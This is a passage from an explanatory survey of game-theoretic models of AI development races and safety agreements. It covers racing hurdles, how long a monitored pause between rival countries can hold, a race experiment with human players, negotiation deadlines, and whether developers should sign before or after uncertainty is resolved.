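Gan sets r at 0.25 per cent and κ at 0.075 a month. The prize is worth three times each lab's other stakes, so π is 0.6 with two labs, 0.5 with three and about 0.43 with four. The table gives the resulting hurdles in per cent a month. The last column uses an alternative formula from the same paper.

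| Labs | Nr | κ(N − 1)π | Racing hurdle | Hurdle if each lab brings its own hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 8.0 |

With three labs, no lab accepts a month's delay unless it reduces the total hazard 33 times as much as it would have to under a common rule.

In Gan's model, whether a fourth lab makes the others less willing to slow down depends on how risk is counted. The main version divides a fixed total among the labs, so each is responsible for less of it when another joins and has less reason to slow down. In the alternative, each lab adds a fixed amount of risk, and labs become slightly more willing to slow down when their number grows from three to four, because the prize is a smaller part of the industry's value. Total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, since more labs are doing dangerous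 work.

Gan also cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that fragmentation shifts a fixed pool of industry resources towards speed. In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own computing power. An entrant with fresh capital fits Gan's assumption better, while a spin-off that takes staff and chips from an incumbent is closer to a fixed pool. Both analyses compare industries with different numbers of labs. Labs in Gan's model choose their research share only once, so the model cannot show how three labs would behave if they expected a fourth to enter halfway through.

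With three labs, the race takes 18 months and ends in catastrophe with a probability of 75 per cent. A common rule would lengthen the race to 69 months and cut the probability to 6 per cent. These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose κ so that the labs would race at that speed. The exercise shows how strong the contest for the prize would have to be to explain such a race. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent rather than 75, the fitted hurdle is only 1.7 per cent a month.

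Faster safety learning has a different effect in Gan's model than in Fudenberg and Koh's. If safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive in Gan's model, the risk at the old speed falls from 75 to 63 per cent. But the labs respond by raising the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50 to 61 per cent, so the risk falls only to 66 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can avoid all danger by staying level with the threshold, and when the threshold moves faster they give up less by doing so. Gan's labs have no safe speed, and better safety research reduces the amount of risk that another month's delay would remove at a given speed. Developers that expect a breakthrough in safety research might therefore slow down or speed up, depending on whether it would give them a safe pace or only lower the risk at every pace.

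In Gan's model, one lab slowing down alone does little to reduce the risk. If one of the three labs cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The risk falls to 57 per cent, and this drop is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve. Labs would slow to the coordinated pace without a rule if each published its capability findings immediately, since none could then get ahead. Gan treats this as an ideal case because, in practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

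### What the hurdle implies for the White House accord

Gan also applies the model to the White House accord, which covers safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. Each lab can still choose its research share, so the hurdle stays at 8.3 per cent and the race does not slow down. A voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, because each lab would gain by breaking it.

The audits could still reduce risk by making labs do more safety work. If every lab raised safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. Part of the benefit would be lost because labs would put the other 75 per cent into capability research, leaving no computing power for customers. If labs made the same safety effort and also followed a common rule on speed, the probability would be about 4 per cent.

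The conclusion that the accord will not slow the race follows almost directly from Gan's model. The labs choose only their research share, so a policy can change their speed only if it changes their reasons for choosing that share. Gan does not model the audits themselves, so the analysis leaves out the possibility that an auditor persuades a company to delay a dangerous system.

Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that audits of unreleased systems could also make pacing easier to sustain, by limiting how long a company can race in secret. But this would help only if rivals learned what the auditors found, and Gan points out that the accord does not require companies to publish the results.

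### People playing the race for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of the safe-or-unsafe race. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338, who played in pairs as rival companies. Safe development moved a player forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. In each round, both players earned 1 point if they both chose safe development and 2 points if they both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6.

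The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split them. A winner could then lose everything through a setback. The chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, for a winner who had always been unsafe, and proportionally lower for one who had been unsafe only some of the time. Losers kept what they had earned.

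Over the expected length of nine rounds, two players who are always safe earn 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe earn 68 each before accounting for setbacks, but only about 27 on average when the maximum risk is 60 per cent. At that risk, both players would earn more by agreeing to be safe, but either could win the prize by cheating.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses, and the data did not support them. From the second round onwards, players chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent, and 64 per cent of the time in a group with a 10 per cent maximum, which the researchers added later. Players' appetite for risk, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices either.

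The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players followed their rivals. If the rival had just been unsafe, the odds that a player would be unsafe were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 70 per cent.

Players who were behind also chose unsafe development more often, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, being one step further behind would raise a 50 per cent chance of an unsafe choice to about 57 per cent. This effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). The effect reversed when a player had just been unsafe and the rival safe. It is still plausible on other grounds that followers are tempted to cut corners.

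A laboratory game can show how people respond to a change in incentives when everything else stays the same. Here, the researchers changed only the maximum risk. They did not assign players to be behind or to face an unsafe rival, so the patterns seen among those players are associations and may not be causal. They also did not vary the competition, for instance by adding a new rival.

Generalizing from players to companies is even harder. Each player decided alone within two minutes, with a few pounds at stake, and a setback hurt nobody else. A company's decision passes through managers, engineers and lawyers, and the company has customers and a reputation to lose. Players also saw their rival's choice, progress and accumulated risk after every round. Developers lack this information about each other, so they may find it harder than the players did to match a rival's restraint.

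Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, varied the number of competitors, but their players were AI language models. In races with three to five players, unsafe choices did not become consistently more or less frequent as the group grew, and the patterns differed between models. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated the payoffs. Their choices are therefore weak evidence about strategy, and even weaker evidence about how a company would react to a new rival.

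## How do deadlines and closing windows affect agreements?

A set end date for talks mostly affects when the parties sign and whether they sign at all. A rival's progress affects how long they can keep to what they signed, because a pause both sides would accept this year may become too risky for one of them two years later if the rival is catching up. A deadline inside the agreement, such as a limit on how long safety work may delay a new model, restricts what else the parties can promise.

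### A date for the end of the talks

Bargainers often settle at the last moment. In experiments published in 1988, Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker gave people a fixed time to bargain and found that agreements bunched just before it ran out. This deadline effect persisted when the researchers changed the set-up, while other features of the outcome varied much more. Lawsuits follow a similar pattern. Williams reported in 1983 that, in one sample, 70 per cent of cases settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13 per cent on the day of the trial.

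One explanation is that whoever makes the last possible offer can present it as take it or leave it, so each side gains by waiting until the other has no time to reply, at the risk of running out of time. *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* (Karagözoğlu and Kocher, 2019) compared bargainers under different amounts of time pressure. First proposals, concessions and settlements were very similar, but people under more pressure more often failed to agree and were less likely to split equally. The rise in failures was larger among pairs whose first proposals conflicted more. If companies behave similarly, a summit or a coming statute could speed up a deal between developers that nearly agree, but make a deal less likely if they are far apart.

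A deal can also fail even when both sides would gain from it and both know the deadline. Courtois and Tazdaït (2011), in *Bargaining over a climate deal*, model rich countries offering to pay poor ones to stop deforestation. The rich side doesn't know the lowest payment the poor side will accept. It can make one offer in each of two rounds, and the talks collapse if the poor side rejects both.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that saving the forest is worth 10 to the rich side and that the poor side's minimum is either 2 or 6. An offer of 6 always succeeds and leaves the rich side with 4. An offer of 2 leaves the rich side with 8 if the minimum is 2 and nothing if it is 6. The rich side therefore offers 6 immediately if it thinks the higher minimum is more likely. Otherwise, its choice depends on how much damage a delay would do. If the damage is large, it makes a middling offer first and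 a generous one in the second round, so a poor side with the higher minimum signs late. If the damage is small, it makes low offers in both rounds, and a poor side with the higher minimum never signs.

The parties in this model are more likely to fail to reach an agreement when waiting does them little harm. Two developers negotiating a pause could have the same problem, since neither knows exactly what the other would need in return. A developer that felt its lead was safe for another year might hold out for favorable terms and end up with no agreement.

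### Why a lasting deal is harder to negotiate

The previous sections covered whether states would keep an agreement, but they must first settle its terms. Fearon (1998) points out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that the two problems interact. An agreement that both sides expect to last is easier to enforce, for the reasons given earlier, but harder to negotiate, because each side will be bound by the terms for longer and so has more reason to hold out for better ones.

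The payoff table from the first section can illustrate the conflict. Suppose two developers, A and B, can sign either of two pacts. One gives A 3.5 per period and B 2.5, and the other reverses these payoffs. Until they sign, they race and get 1 each per period. With a discount factor of 0.9, a developer does better by racing for up to four periods and then getting its preferred pact than by accepting the other pact today. With a discount factor of 0.7, this holds for only one period of racing. Either pact is self-enforcing at both discount factors if racing against a restrained rival still yields 5.

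If the developers in this example expected a 22 per cent chance in each period of a shock that ends the agreement's value, their effective discount factor would fall from 0.9 to about 0.7. They would then have less reason to hold out, so they might sign sooner, but they would also have less reason to keep their word afterwards. If the chance were above about 31 per cent, the pact would be unenforceable.

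### Estimates of how long a leader can wait

A rival's progress creates a deadline that negotiators don't choose, and its date is a matter of judgement. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development, has published estimates for the United States and China. Its scenario *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown" by both countries.

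In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options for the United States acting alone. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies might have to spend all their computing power on serving customers. A more lasting rule would reserve at least 70 per cent of computing power for customers and 25 per cent for safety research that companies would have to publish. A third option would let companies use AI models in their own AI research only if the models had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. The group prefers the fourth option, which is also the hardest to carry out. Outside assessors would estimate the risk that each company creates, and the government would cap it, for example at 1 per cent existential risk a month.

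The group estimates the American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. It argues that much of China's progress comes from copying American models and algorithms, and a halt would leave less to copy. The group therefore expects a purely domestic slowdown to provide at most a year or so of extra time. An international agreement could provide years or even decades, but unused computing power would accumulate under it, which could make development very fast if the agreement collapsed.

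The 18-month race and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe in Gan's model of competing labs also come from the group. It supposes that its risk cap might reduce that chance to about 40 per cent. The group offers these numbers only as examples and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed and the danger. Two other models by Gan still depend on them because no measured figures exist.

### An agreement with a clock

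In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) examines how long two rival countries, a leader and a follower, could keep a pause going. Both stop making their AI more capable, continue their safety research and plan to restart after three years. In Gan's simulations, the chance of a catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race, 27 per cent after a one-year joint pause and 7 per cent after a two-year one. These figures assume that the danger ends once one country completes its development safely. If the other country's programme stays dangerous, the chance after a two-year pause is 79 per cent.

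Each country also has to worry that the other will resume work in secret. The response window is the time a party has to respond to a secret breach before the breach becomes decisive. Gan assumes that the follower starts six months behind and could overtake a halted leader in 12 months, so the leader starts with a 12-month window if it can restart immediately. At first, 81 per cent of the follower's progress comes from the leader's ideas, and the follower slows as it runs out of ideas to copy.

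The window shrinks even if nobody cheats, because both countries keep adding chips during the pause and a secret programme that started later would have more computing power. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which makes the follower's own research twice as fast after a year. Its catch-up time falls to 8.61 months by the end of the first year and 5.74 months by the end of the second, although its models are still as far behind as they were on the first day.

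A shorter window requires better monitoring. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one country breaks the pause and the other doesn't respond, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as in the first section, with different numbers. If inspectors catch the breach in time, the other country resumes racing too, and both get 1.0.

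Let m be the average number of findings a month that inspectors would make if a country were cheating. The chance that they miss a breach throughout a window of w months is e^(−mw). A country keeps its word if the pause pays at least as much as the gamble:

2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw))

This simplifies to

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383

The number ξ measures how tempting a breach is compared with cooperation. Halving the window doubles the monitoring that deterrence requires.

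Both countries also have to agree to the monitoring, so its burden can't exceed what each gains from the pause. Each gains 1.5 by pausing together instead of racing, and Gan assumes that monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, where m is the number of findings a month. Neither will therefore accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.0556, findings a month. At that limit, the shortest window that still allows deterrence is 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.89 months. In a shorter window, deterring a breach would take more monitoring than either country would accept.

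| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Since the payoff from racing is 1.0, both countries would still pay for the monitoring at month 18 but would refuse at month 24. The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on the pause lacks enough support. Plan A's pause would have to last five years.

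In this model, inspectors need to catch only 32 per cent of breaches in time to deter cheating. A government that insisted on a 90 per cent chance of catching a breach would need about 0.19 findings a month on the first day of the pause, more than three times the rate either country would pay for.

The model also treats each review date separately, so it leaves out two possible effects. By the backward reasoning described earlier, two governments that both expected support to run out at month 18.9 might lose confidence in the pause well before then. But Gan notes that repeated renewals could make agreement easier by giving each side more future cooperation to lose.

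### What moves the date

The table below shows how the last month of support moves when one assumption changes.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month of support |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supported |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
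| The leader would win 55 per cent of control in a race, not 50 | 10.8 |
| The follower has the leader's computing power and copies nothing | Never supported |

If monitoring costs half as much, timing no longer matters. By month 31.8 of the three-year pause, a secret programme would have too little time to catch up before the planned restart.

Equal safety research also makes a pause easier to sustain. In the basic example, the follower learns about safety at only half the leader's full-speed rate. If the agreement makes it match the leader, the simulated risk of a catastrophe under a three-year pause falls by about a third. Neither country gets this benefit if it races or breaks out, so both have more reason to cooperate. They can then keep the pause going with a window as short as 5.44 months. Inspectors would have to verify the safety research too, but the gain remains unless this raises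 the cost of monitoring by more than 27 per cent.

The cost of monitoring has a large effect on the date, but it is among the inputs with the least evidence. In a podcast summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox report that verification hardware might add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Nobody has converted this seemingly small figure into the units of Gan's model. The model also leaves out the security risk of opening data centres to foreign inspectors. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a country's security.

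More equal rivals have less time to respond. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, because it would not slow down as it ran out of ideas to copy. The two countries could not even begin a pause at the basic cost of monitoring, but they could if monitoring cost half as much.

The 18.9-month date is also sensitive to other assumptions. Gan's payoffs are based on a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe in a race and 10 per cent under a joint pause, whereas the simulated risks are 80 and 2.3 per cent. With the simulated risks, racing is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a breach, so its threat to restart isn't credible and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is survivable enough for the threat to work, but support for the pause runs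 out at month 10.4. If the danger of full-speed development is 25 per cent instead of 75, the pause is worth so much less that support ends at month 0.1.

The model also assumes that overtaking a halted leader is decisive. In the simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day and met no response for three years would overtake the leader. But once the leader restarted, it would still reach the final milestone first, because the follower's research is much slower. A breach is therefore a threat only if a temporary lead is useful in itself.

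Gan is the sole author of the paper, a preprint from November 2026. Gan used an AI system to derive and check the algebra and write the code, then checked the output. The paper's main contribution is to show how a pause can weaken while the visible gap between the countries stays the same. Powell's declining states, by contrast, could see the balance of power shifting. The dates depend on values Gan chose for illustration.

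Applying the result to companies takes further assumptions. The model has two governments, each able to restart its country's whole programme, and a single rate of monitoring that covers everything. An agreement among companies would probably have more members, each of which would also have to clear Gan's racing hurdle from the previous section. If leading companies are closer to each other in computing power than the two countries in the example, their windows would also be shorter. Companies that share a government might benefit, because it could inspect all of them and punish a breach without anyone having to race.

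### A cap on danger and a cap on delay

A regulator worried about both accidents and foreign rivals may want to promise that AI development will never be too dangerous and that it will not fall too far behind schedule. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when the regulator can keep both promises. The first caps the risk of catastrophe in any month. The second requires that no stage of development arrive more than a year late, because the AI Futures Project thinks China would need roughly a year to catch up.

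Whether the promises are compatible depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model in Gan's scenario would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. The cap is 0.0492, or about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies. Safety research therefore has to cut the final model's hazard by a factor of about 57, which is 5.8 halvings.

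In the main version of the scenario, a developer that spent all its computing power on safety would need 2.9 months for each halving, or 17.2 months in total. If safety research is only a times as productive as that, it needs 17.2/a months. Development takes 18 months at full speed and may run a year late, so both promises can hold only if

17.2/a ≤ 18 + 12

Keeping both promises requires a, the productivity of safety research, to be at least 0.57. Below that value, no rule makes this possible, however it arranges pauses and slowdowns.

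Even 0.57 is too optimistic, since a developer that spent everything on safety for 30 months would never build the final model. Gan therefore looks for a plan a developer could follow, in which it spends the first year entirely on safety research and then repeats the full-speed development path a year late. Since computing power quadruples in that year, the same development work takes one eighth of the developer's computing power instead of half, leaving the rest for safety. A developer following this plan can keep both promises if a is at least 0.69. Gan doesn't establish whether any plan would work for values between 0.57 and 0.69.

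At a productivity of 0.69, the plan reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 8 per cent, but customers get no service from the developer for 30 months. Over five years, they lose 13 per cent of the value of its services. If the regulator can be sure that a is at least 1, another plan needs only 7.5 months of safety research at the start, and customers lose 4.1 per cent.

If safety research is less productive than expected, the developer has to break one of its promises. Slowing down just enough to respect the cap makes it finish 25 months late if the research is half as productive as expected, and 52 months late if it is a quarter as productive. A rival that needed a year to catch up would have overtaken it long before then.

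Rules that set how companies use their computing power fix the schedule but let the danger vary. In Gan's scenario, a developer that can spend only 7.7 per cent of its computing power on making models more capable finishes exactly a year late, whatever its safety research achieves. If that research achieves nothing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the developer spends longer operating dangerous models without making them safer. The White House accord's dated milestones guarantee less than either approach because they limit neither danger nor delay.

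The cap in Gan's scenario is also weaker than it may sound. A hazard of 0.0492 means a chance of catastrophe of less than 5 per cent in any one month, but a developer that stayed at the cap for 30 months would face a 77 per cent chance. The plans described above carry much less risk because they reach the cap only near the end.

The timing of a pause also matters. In the main scenario, a year of extra safety research is most valuable at the start, when the models are least dangerous and all the later risk is still to come. A pause at that point reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 15 per cent if the developer then follows its original path. Waiting can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings lose their value. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of what the developer learned at the start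 is useless by the end, the best time to pause is month 9.2. With those assumptions and a cap about three times as loose, only a pause that starts between months 13.5 and 15.8 keeps both promises. The developer learns too little of lasting use from an earlier pause, and by the time of a later one it has already broken the cap.

Like the model of the two-country pause, this one comes from a single-author preprint and uses the AI Futures Project's numbers, so the two do not independently confirm each other. Gan calculated the productivity of safety research by assuming that a year's pause would reduce the risk from 75 per cent to 40 per cent, the same reduction the AI Futures Project supposed its own risk cap might achieve. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, so a regulator that made both promises today could not know whether they were compatible.

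## Is it better to sign before or after the uncertainty is resolved?

Two developers that would sign an agreement today might refuse the same one in two years, because by then they will know more about who is winning and which safety rules work. Agreement tends to be harder once developers know who is winning, but any agreement they can still reach will be better because they know which rules work.

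### Signing before anyone knows who will lead

Suppose two labs are developing the same technology and either could end up ahead. In this invented example, the leader gets 10 and the laggard gets 0 without a deal. With a deal, the leader gets 9 and the laggard gets 5. The total is higher with the deal because it prevents some of the waste and accidents of a race.

A lab that puts its chance of leading at p expects 10p without the deal and 9p + 5(1 − p) with it. It signs if

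5 + 4p ≥ 10p

or when p is at most 5/6, about 83 per cent. Two evenly matched labs expect 5 each without the deal and 7 each with it, so both sign. A lab that knows it leads compares 9 with 10 and refuses.

The labs sign early because they are behind a veil of uncertainty, meaning they do not yet know who will gain or lose from a rule. Kolstad (2003), in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, traces the term to Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, who used it in 1985 to explain how a society can agree on a constitution. People who do not know what position they will end up in have reason to choose rules they could accept in any position. The political scientist Oran Young later applied the idea to environmental treaties.

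The time for signing may run out well before the race is decided, because a lab that thinks it has an 85 per cent chance of leading already refuses the deal. One lab's overconfidence is enough to stop it. If both labs put their own chance at 90 per cent, each expects a payoff of 9 without the deal and 8.6 with it, so both refuse. They can't both be right, and if the true odds are even, each gives up 2 by refusing. Comparing test results might correct the mistake, but it might also show one lab that it really is ahead.

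Different terms can make labs willing to sign in more situations. If the leader keeps 9.5 and the laggard gets 4.5, a lab signs as long as it puts its chance of leading at 90 per cent or less. If the split is 9 and 5 instead, the laggard could pay the leader 2. The leader would then get 11 and sign even after learning that it had won, and the laggard would still get 3. Signing before the uncertainty is resolved is therefore most valuable when the parties cannot make side payments, perhaps because competition law forbids them or the parties cannot agree on a price.

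Even after signing early, the leader is tempted to back out, because once it knows that it leads, it gains 1 by breaking the deal. It needs a reason to comply that is worth more than 1, such as a fine, a deposit it would forfeit or the prospect of future cooperation. If a capability jump raises the leader's payoff without a deal from 10 to 20, the reason has to be worth more than 11, and a fine of 5 agreed beforehand would no longer be enough.

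### Three countries and a shared atmosphere

*International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Na and Shin, 1998) turned this argument into a formal model of countries negotiating over pollution. Similar countries form coalitions more easily, and countries look more similar before they learn how a problem will affect each of them. Na and Shin conclude that earlier negotiations are more likely to produce an agreement, and that better scientific information may even do harm.

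*International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2010) restates the model in a form that allows a worked example. Three countries can each cut emissions by an amount y, at a cost of y²/2. Each unit of cuts, whichever country makes it, is worth 1 to one country, 2 to another and 3 to the third. The countries know these values but not which country has which, so each expects a unit to be worth 2 to it.

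If all three countries cooperate, they maximise their joint payoff by cutting 6 units each. The total cut of 18 units is worth 36 to each country on average, and its own cut costs it 18, leaving 18. If one country stays out, it cuts 2 units and the other two cut 4 each. The total of 10 units is worth 20 to the outsider on average, and its own cut costs it 2, so it also gets 18. Each country is therefore indifferent between joining and staying out, and the full coalition holds because Finus and Pintassilgo assume that an indifferent country joins.

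If the countries learn their values before they negotiate, the one with a value of 1 would get nothing from the full coalition and 10.5 from staying out, so it stays out. The other two can't sustain a coalition without it. All three then act alone, and their combined payoff falls from 54 to 29. If their values were less unequal, two of the three might still cooperate.

The example supports early signing, but the result depends heavily on enforcement. The country with the lowest value would gain 10.5 by leaving once it learned its position, and the model assumes it cannot leave. Full cooperation also depends on there being only three countries, as Kolstad and Ulph (2008) point out in *Learning and international environmental agreements*. In Finus and Pintassilgo's version with four or more countries, three sign if they must decide before learning, and two sign if they decide after. Early signing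 still helps, but if ten countries shared the problem, most would stay out either way.

### When the uncertainty is about the danger itself

Developers may also all face the same uncertainty about how dangerous their technology is. Kolstad studied this kind of uncertainty in a model where each country either pollutes or stops. Stopping costs a country 1 and spares every country, including itself, a harm of γ. A coalition holds together only if it is just large enough for its members to gain by stopping, so its size is the smallest whole number above 1/γ. Members of a coalition this size stay because the rest would no longer gain by stopping if one left, whereas a larger coalition would carry on without the departing member.

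Suppose there are ten countries and γ is equally likely to be 0.45 or 0.15. If the countries know γ before they join, three sign when the harm is high and seven when it is low. If they never learn γ, they act on the average of 0.3 and four sign. If they learn γ after joining but before acting, three sign, and they stop polluting only if the harm is high. The table gives the results for these invented values.

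| When countries learn the harm | Average number of signatories | Average total gain from the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4 | 8 |
| Before joining | 5 | 7 |
| After joining, before acting | 3 | 5.25 |

Learning before joining produces the most signatures, whereas in Na and Shin's model it produces fewer. But the larger coalition forms when stopping pollution achieves the least, so the average gain is lower than if the countries had never learned anything. Kolstad and Ulph, who combine Kolstad's 2007 article with earlier work by Ulph, similarly find that more countries sign on average if they learn first. The prospect of learning usually makes those countries worse off, however, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of whether waiting helped.

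AI developers cannot choose never to learn, because evidence will arrive whether or not they sign. They can choose only between the last two rows, and in this example waiting is better, with a gain of 7 instead of 5.25. Waiting is not always better, because if low harm is likely enough, countries that sign before they learn can also form a second, larger coalition that holds together.

Finus and Pintassilgo compare the two kinds of uncertainty in a model where countries choose how much to cut emissions. When only the overall benefit is uncertain, three countries sign and end up equally well off whether they learn before or after joining. When the uncertainty is about who benefits, signing first is better unless countries can compensate one another. With suitable transfers, the timing makes no difference for up to eight countries, and waiting is better for nine or more. Differences between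 countries then help, because those that care most can pay the others to join. Fujita's *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements* also extends Na and Shin's model to more countries, under different assumptions, and finds no significant difference between negotiating before and after learning.

These are all small theoretical models, and changing one assumption can reverse the answer. The most consistent result across them is that early signing is valuable when the parties don't know who will win and cannot compensate one another afterwards. Those conditions describe rival AI developers fairly well, at least while several of them still think they could lead.

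### Two promises about a future winner

Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, an AI company would promise to give away a large share of its profits if they ever became extremely large compared with the world economy. The proposal is deliberately designed for companies to sign before they know whether they will earn such profits. Suppose a company sees a 1 per cent chance of a trillion-dollar windfall and pledges a fifth of it. The pledge has an expected cost of 2 billion dollars when the company signs, but 200 billion once the windfall arrives, and few boards would volunteer to make it then.

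In the two-lab deal, each lab gives up part of a win in return for insurance against losing. Under the Windfall Clause, the money would go to the public, so a losing company would get little or nothing back. Signing before the winner is known makes the promise cheap but not profitable, so the company would need some other reason to sign, such as goodwill, easier recruitment or less hostility from governments.

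The clause might also slow a race slightly by making victory less valuable. If each of the three labs in Gan's model pledged a fifth of the prize, the racing hurdle would fall from 8.3 to 7.4 per cent a month, but the labs would still race. The clause would need careful drafting, because a winner would have a strong motive to move profits to a company outside the pledge or to challenge the pledge in court. No frontier developer is known to have signed such a clause.

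In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

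An overconfident company that is sure it will lead refuses the two-lab deal because it expects to be the one that has to give something up. But it can easily promise to help the winner, because it expects never to have to do so. Such a promise is therefore weak evidence that the company would accept losing.

OpenAI's promise to stop competing would be hardest to keep when a rival was ahead but OpenAI could still catch up. If OpenAI had a 40 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 10, it would give up an expected gain of 4 by stopping, unless the winner shared the gains. The charter did not require other companies to share anything or to make the same promise. It also named no outside body to decide whether a rival shared OpenAI's values or was close enough to success, so OpenAI could always conclude that no rival qualified. OpenAI is not known to have invoked the promise.

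If all the leading developers made the same promise and agreed on a judge, the effect could be much larger. A leader that expected its rivals to stop competing could slow down for safety work. But each developer would also have a reason to rush to meet the trigger condition first, since its rivals would then help it. The promise could therefore make the end of a race safer but the earlier part more dangerous.

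### How the date of signing affects research

Parties also change their behaviour before and after they sign. Schmidt and Strausz (2011), in *The Timing of Climate Agreements under Multiple Externalities*, study two countries that can agree on how far to cut emissions but not on how much research to do, since research is harder to monitor. The countries can set targets before or after they invest in research. Research by either country can make cuts cheaper for both.

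An early agreement leads to more research. A country that must meet a demanding target gains more from finding a cheaper way to meet it, and its partner benefits from what it learns. Schmidt and Strausz call this a complementarity effect. Under a late agreement, a country that has made its cuts cheaper can expect a higher target, so it has less reason to do the research.

Their model can be adapted to two AI labs that might agree on a level of safety work. Each lab chooses an amount a of safety work and an amount r of research that makes safety work cheaper. Its own net cost is a² − ar + r² − r, where −ar is the saving on safety work and −r is the research's commercial value. A lab gains 1 from each unit of safety work by either lab and 1 from each unit of its rival's research. In a second, unequal case, lab A's research is worth 2 per unit to lab B, perhaps because A's methods are easier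 to copy. The payoffs are:

| | No agreement | Late agreement | Early agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal labs, each | 3.00 | 3.25 | 3.75 |
| Unequal labs, A | 3.00 | 3.25 | 3.17 |
| Unequal labs, B | 4.00 | 4.25 | 5.92 |

When the labs are equal, both prefer to sign early. Each does 1.5 units of research under the early agreement and only 1 under the late one, which is no more than it would do without any agreement.

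When the labs are unequal, the early agreement is still much better in total, at 9.08 against 7.50. But it gives A a higher target than B, so that A will do more of the research that helps B. A bears the cost and would rather wait. A payment of 0.1 from B would persuade A to sign early and still leave B far better off. Without side payments, A vetoes the early agreement. Schmidt and Strausz call this a redistributive effect and show that even a small asymmetry can cause it.

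The developer with the most useful safety research could therefore be the most reluctant to sign early. But the kind of asymmetry matters more than its size. Schmidt and Strausz find that early cooperation can succeed between very different countries if each needs something from the other, for example when one mainly supplies emission cuts and the other mainly supplies research. A company with good safety research and one with a widely used product might make a similar exchange. Schmidt and Strausz assume that both sides will honour any agreement they sign, so their model explains only whether the two sides would sign one.

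Delay can also affect the talks themselves. *Regional initiatives and the cost of delaying binding climate change agreements* (Beccherle and Tirole, 2011) models countries that know binding negotiations will come later, as was the case after the Kyoto and Copenhagen talks. These countries would pollute too much in the meantime anyway, because each bears only part of the harm. Expecting a negotiation makes this worse, since each country also tries to enter the talks in a strong position. One effect the paper identifies is brinkmanship, in which a party gains bargaining power by making failure more harmful to the others.

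Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, explains why preparing for an agreement can be a disadvantage. A country that has already invested in renewable energy can cut emissions cheaply, so it gets a smaller emissions allowance than countries that invested less. Those countries can hold out for easier terms because the agreement would cost them more. If all countries foresee this, they invest too little and can end up worse off than if they had never expected an agreement.

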